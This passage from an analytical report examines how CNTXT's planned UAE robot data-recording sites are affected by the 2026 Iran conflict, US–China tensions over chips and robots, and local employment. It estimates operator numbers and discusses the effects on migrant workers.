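The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on the UAE. The targets included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to DW. First Iran and then the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which delayed deliveries of computer hardware. The war also raised doubts about the safety of the undersea cables that carry the Gulf's data.

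CNTXT's sites are less exposed to shipping delays and attacks than a large data centre. A hundred robots and their cameras could arrive by air if ships were delayed, and a small building in an ordinary commercial district is an unlikely target. The company could also rebuild a mock kitchen in weeks. Losing the recordings would be far worse. Storing them in Mumbai weakens the sovereignty claim but would protect them if the UAE sites were damaged. CNTXT could support the claim and still protect the recordings by keeping one copy in the UAE and another abroad.

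The bigger danger is that people will stay away. Customers may not want to send engineers or prototype robots to a country that came under attack this year, and hotels with few guests have less work to record. BlueFive and AI71 invested in CNTXT in June, after the attacks had begun, but both have roots in the Gulf, and an American robot company has less reason to accept the risk.

Analysts who spoke to DW in June were fairly optimistic. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the political risk had changed but the UAE still had the energy, land and political will to build AI on a large scale. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO expected serious damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the country failed to adapt. Outsiders may find the damage so far hard to judge, because DW cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that the authorities repeatedly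 played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

### Between the United States and China

The American government began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to the UAE in 2023. In May 2025, the two countries agreed on a huge computing campus in Abu Dhabi. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) names six partners for the campus's first large cluster, four of them American (OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco). Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the chip deal was still unfinished in September because of American security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. The deal must have moved forward since, because TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase should be running by the end of the year.

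Limits on chips would hardly affect recording, which needs robots, cameras and fairly ordinary computers, but they would make it harder for TII or the university to train large policies on the recordings. Sovereignty is meant to prevent this gap between collecting data and being able to use it. However, robot policies are much smaller than the largest language models, so even a modest share of the new campus could be enough to train them.

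China is the more awkward problem for CNTXT. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by DW, the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. That can't be true of the whole country, since American officials were still worried about such ties two years later and Chinese robot companies are now looking for partners there. The break was probably limited to sensitive technology, such as chips, and to certain companies, the best known being the Abu Dhabi group G42.

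The American government agencies that CNTXT wants as customers may object to a supplier that runs Chinese robots, which carry cameras and often connect to the maker's servers. American robots would avoid this objection but might cost several times as much. CNTXT could keep Chinese machines at one site and American ones at the other, but the two sets of recordings would be harder to combine.

American rules already affect who can work for CNTXT. The terms for its app exclude contributors who live in countries under comprehensive sanctions by the United States, the UAE, Britain or the European Union. Most companies that make payments across borders have similar rules. Still, a company that needs American customers will find it hard to ignore American policy, whatever the UAE prefers.

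### Local jobs

CNTXT hasn't published a figure for jobs at the sites. The nearest comparison is Lianhe Sowell's forecast of more than 2,000 skilled jobs at its plant, or about one for every $66,000 invested. At that rate, $50 million would create about 750 jobs. But CNTXT will spend some of its money in the United States and some on placing robots with businesses, and a recording site doesn't need a production line.

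The floor area gives a more realistic estimate. At the densities of the Chinese centres, the sites would hold 11 to 93 robots. With one and a half to two operators per robot, as in Wuhan and Beijing, CNTXT would need between 17 and 186 operators, plus engineers and people to prepare the rooms. Long opening hours would raise the number, and using part of the space for offices would lower it.

The best-paid jobs are likely to be in the UAE. CNTXT's careers page lists its lead roles in robotics, machine learning and software in Abu Dhabi. It also advertises jobs in "multiple countries" for data collectors and for annotators who label recordings for robots, so much of the sites' routine work could go to people elsewhere. Operators have to be near the robots unless CNTXT lets them control them over the internet, where delays make fine movements harder.

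Few of the operators are likely to be Emirati. Only about a tenth of the UAE's residents are citizens, and many of them prefer government jobs. Federal rules require private companies with 50 or more employees to hire a growing share of Emiratis for skilled work, but the rules generally don't apply in free zones. CNTXT FZCO, the company behind the app, is a free-zone company, so it may have no quota to meet if it also runs the sites.

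Successful robots would also eliminate some jobs in hotels and warehouses, most of them held by foreigners. The UAE might count that as a gain, because it would need fewer workers from abroad. The job losses would hurt the workers, who might have to leave the country, and families in places such as India and the Philippines who depend on the money they send home.
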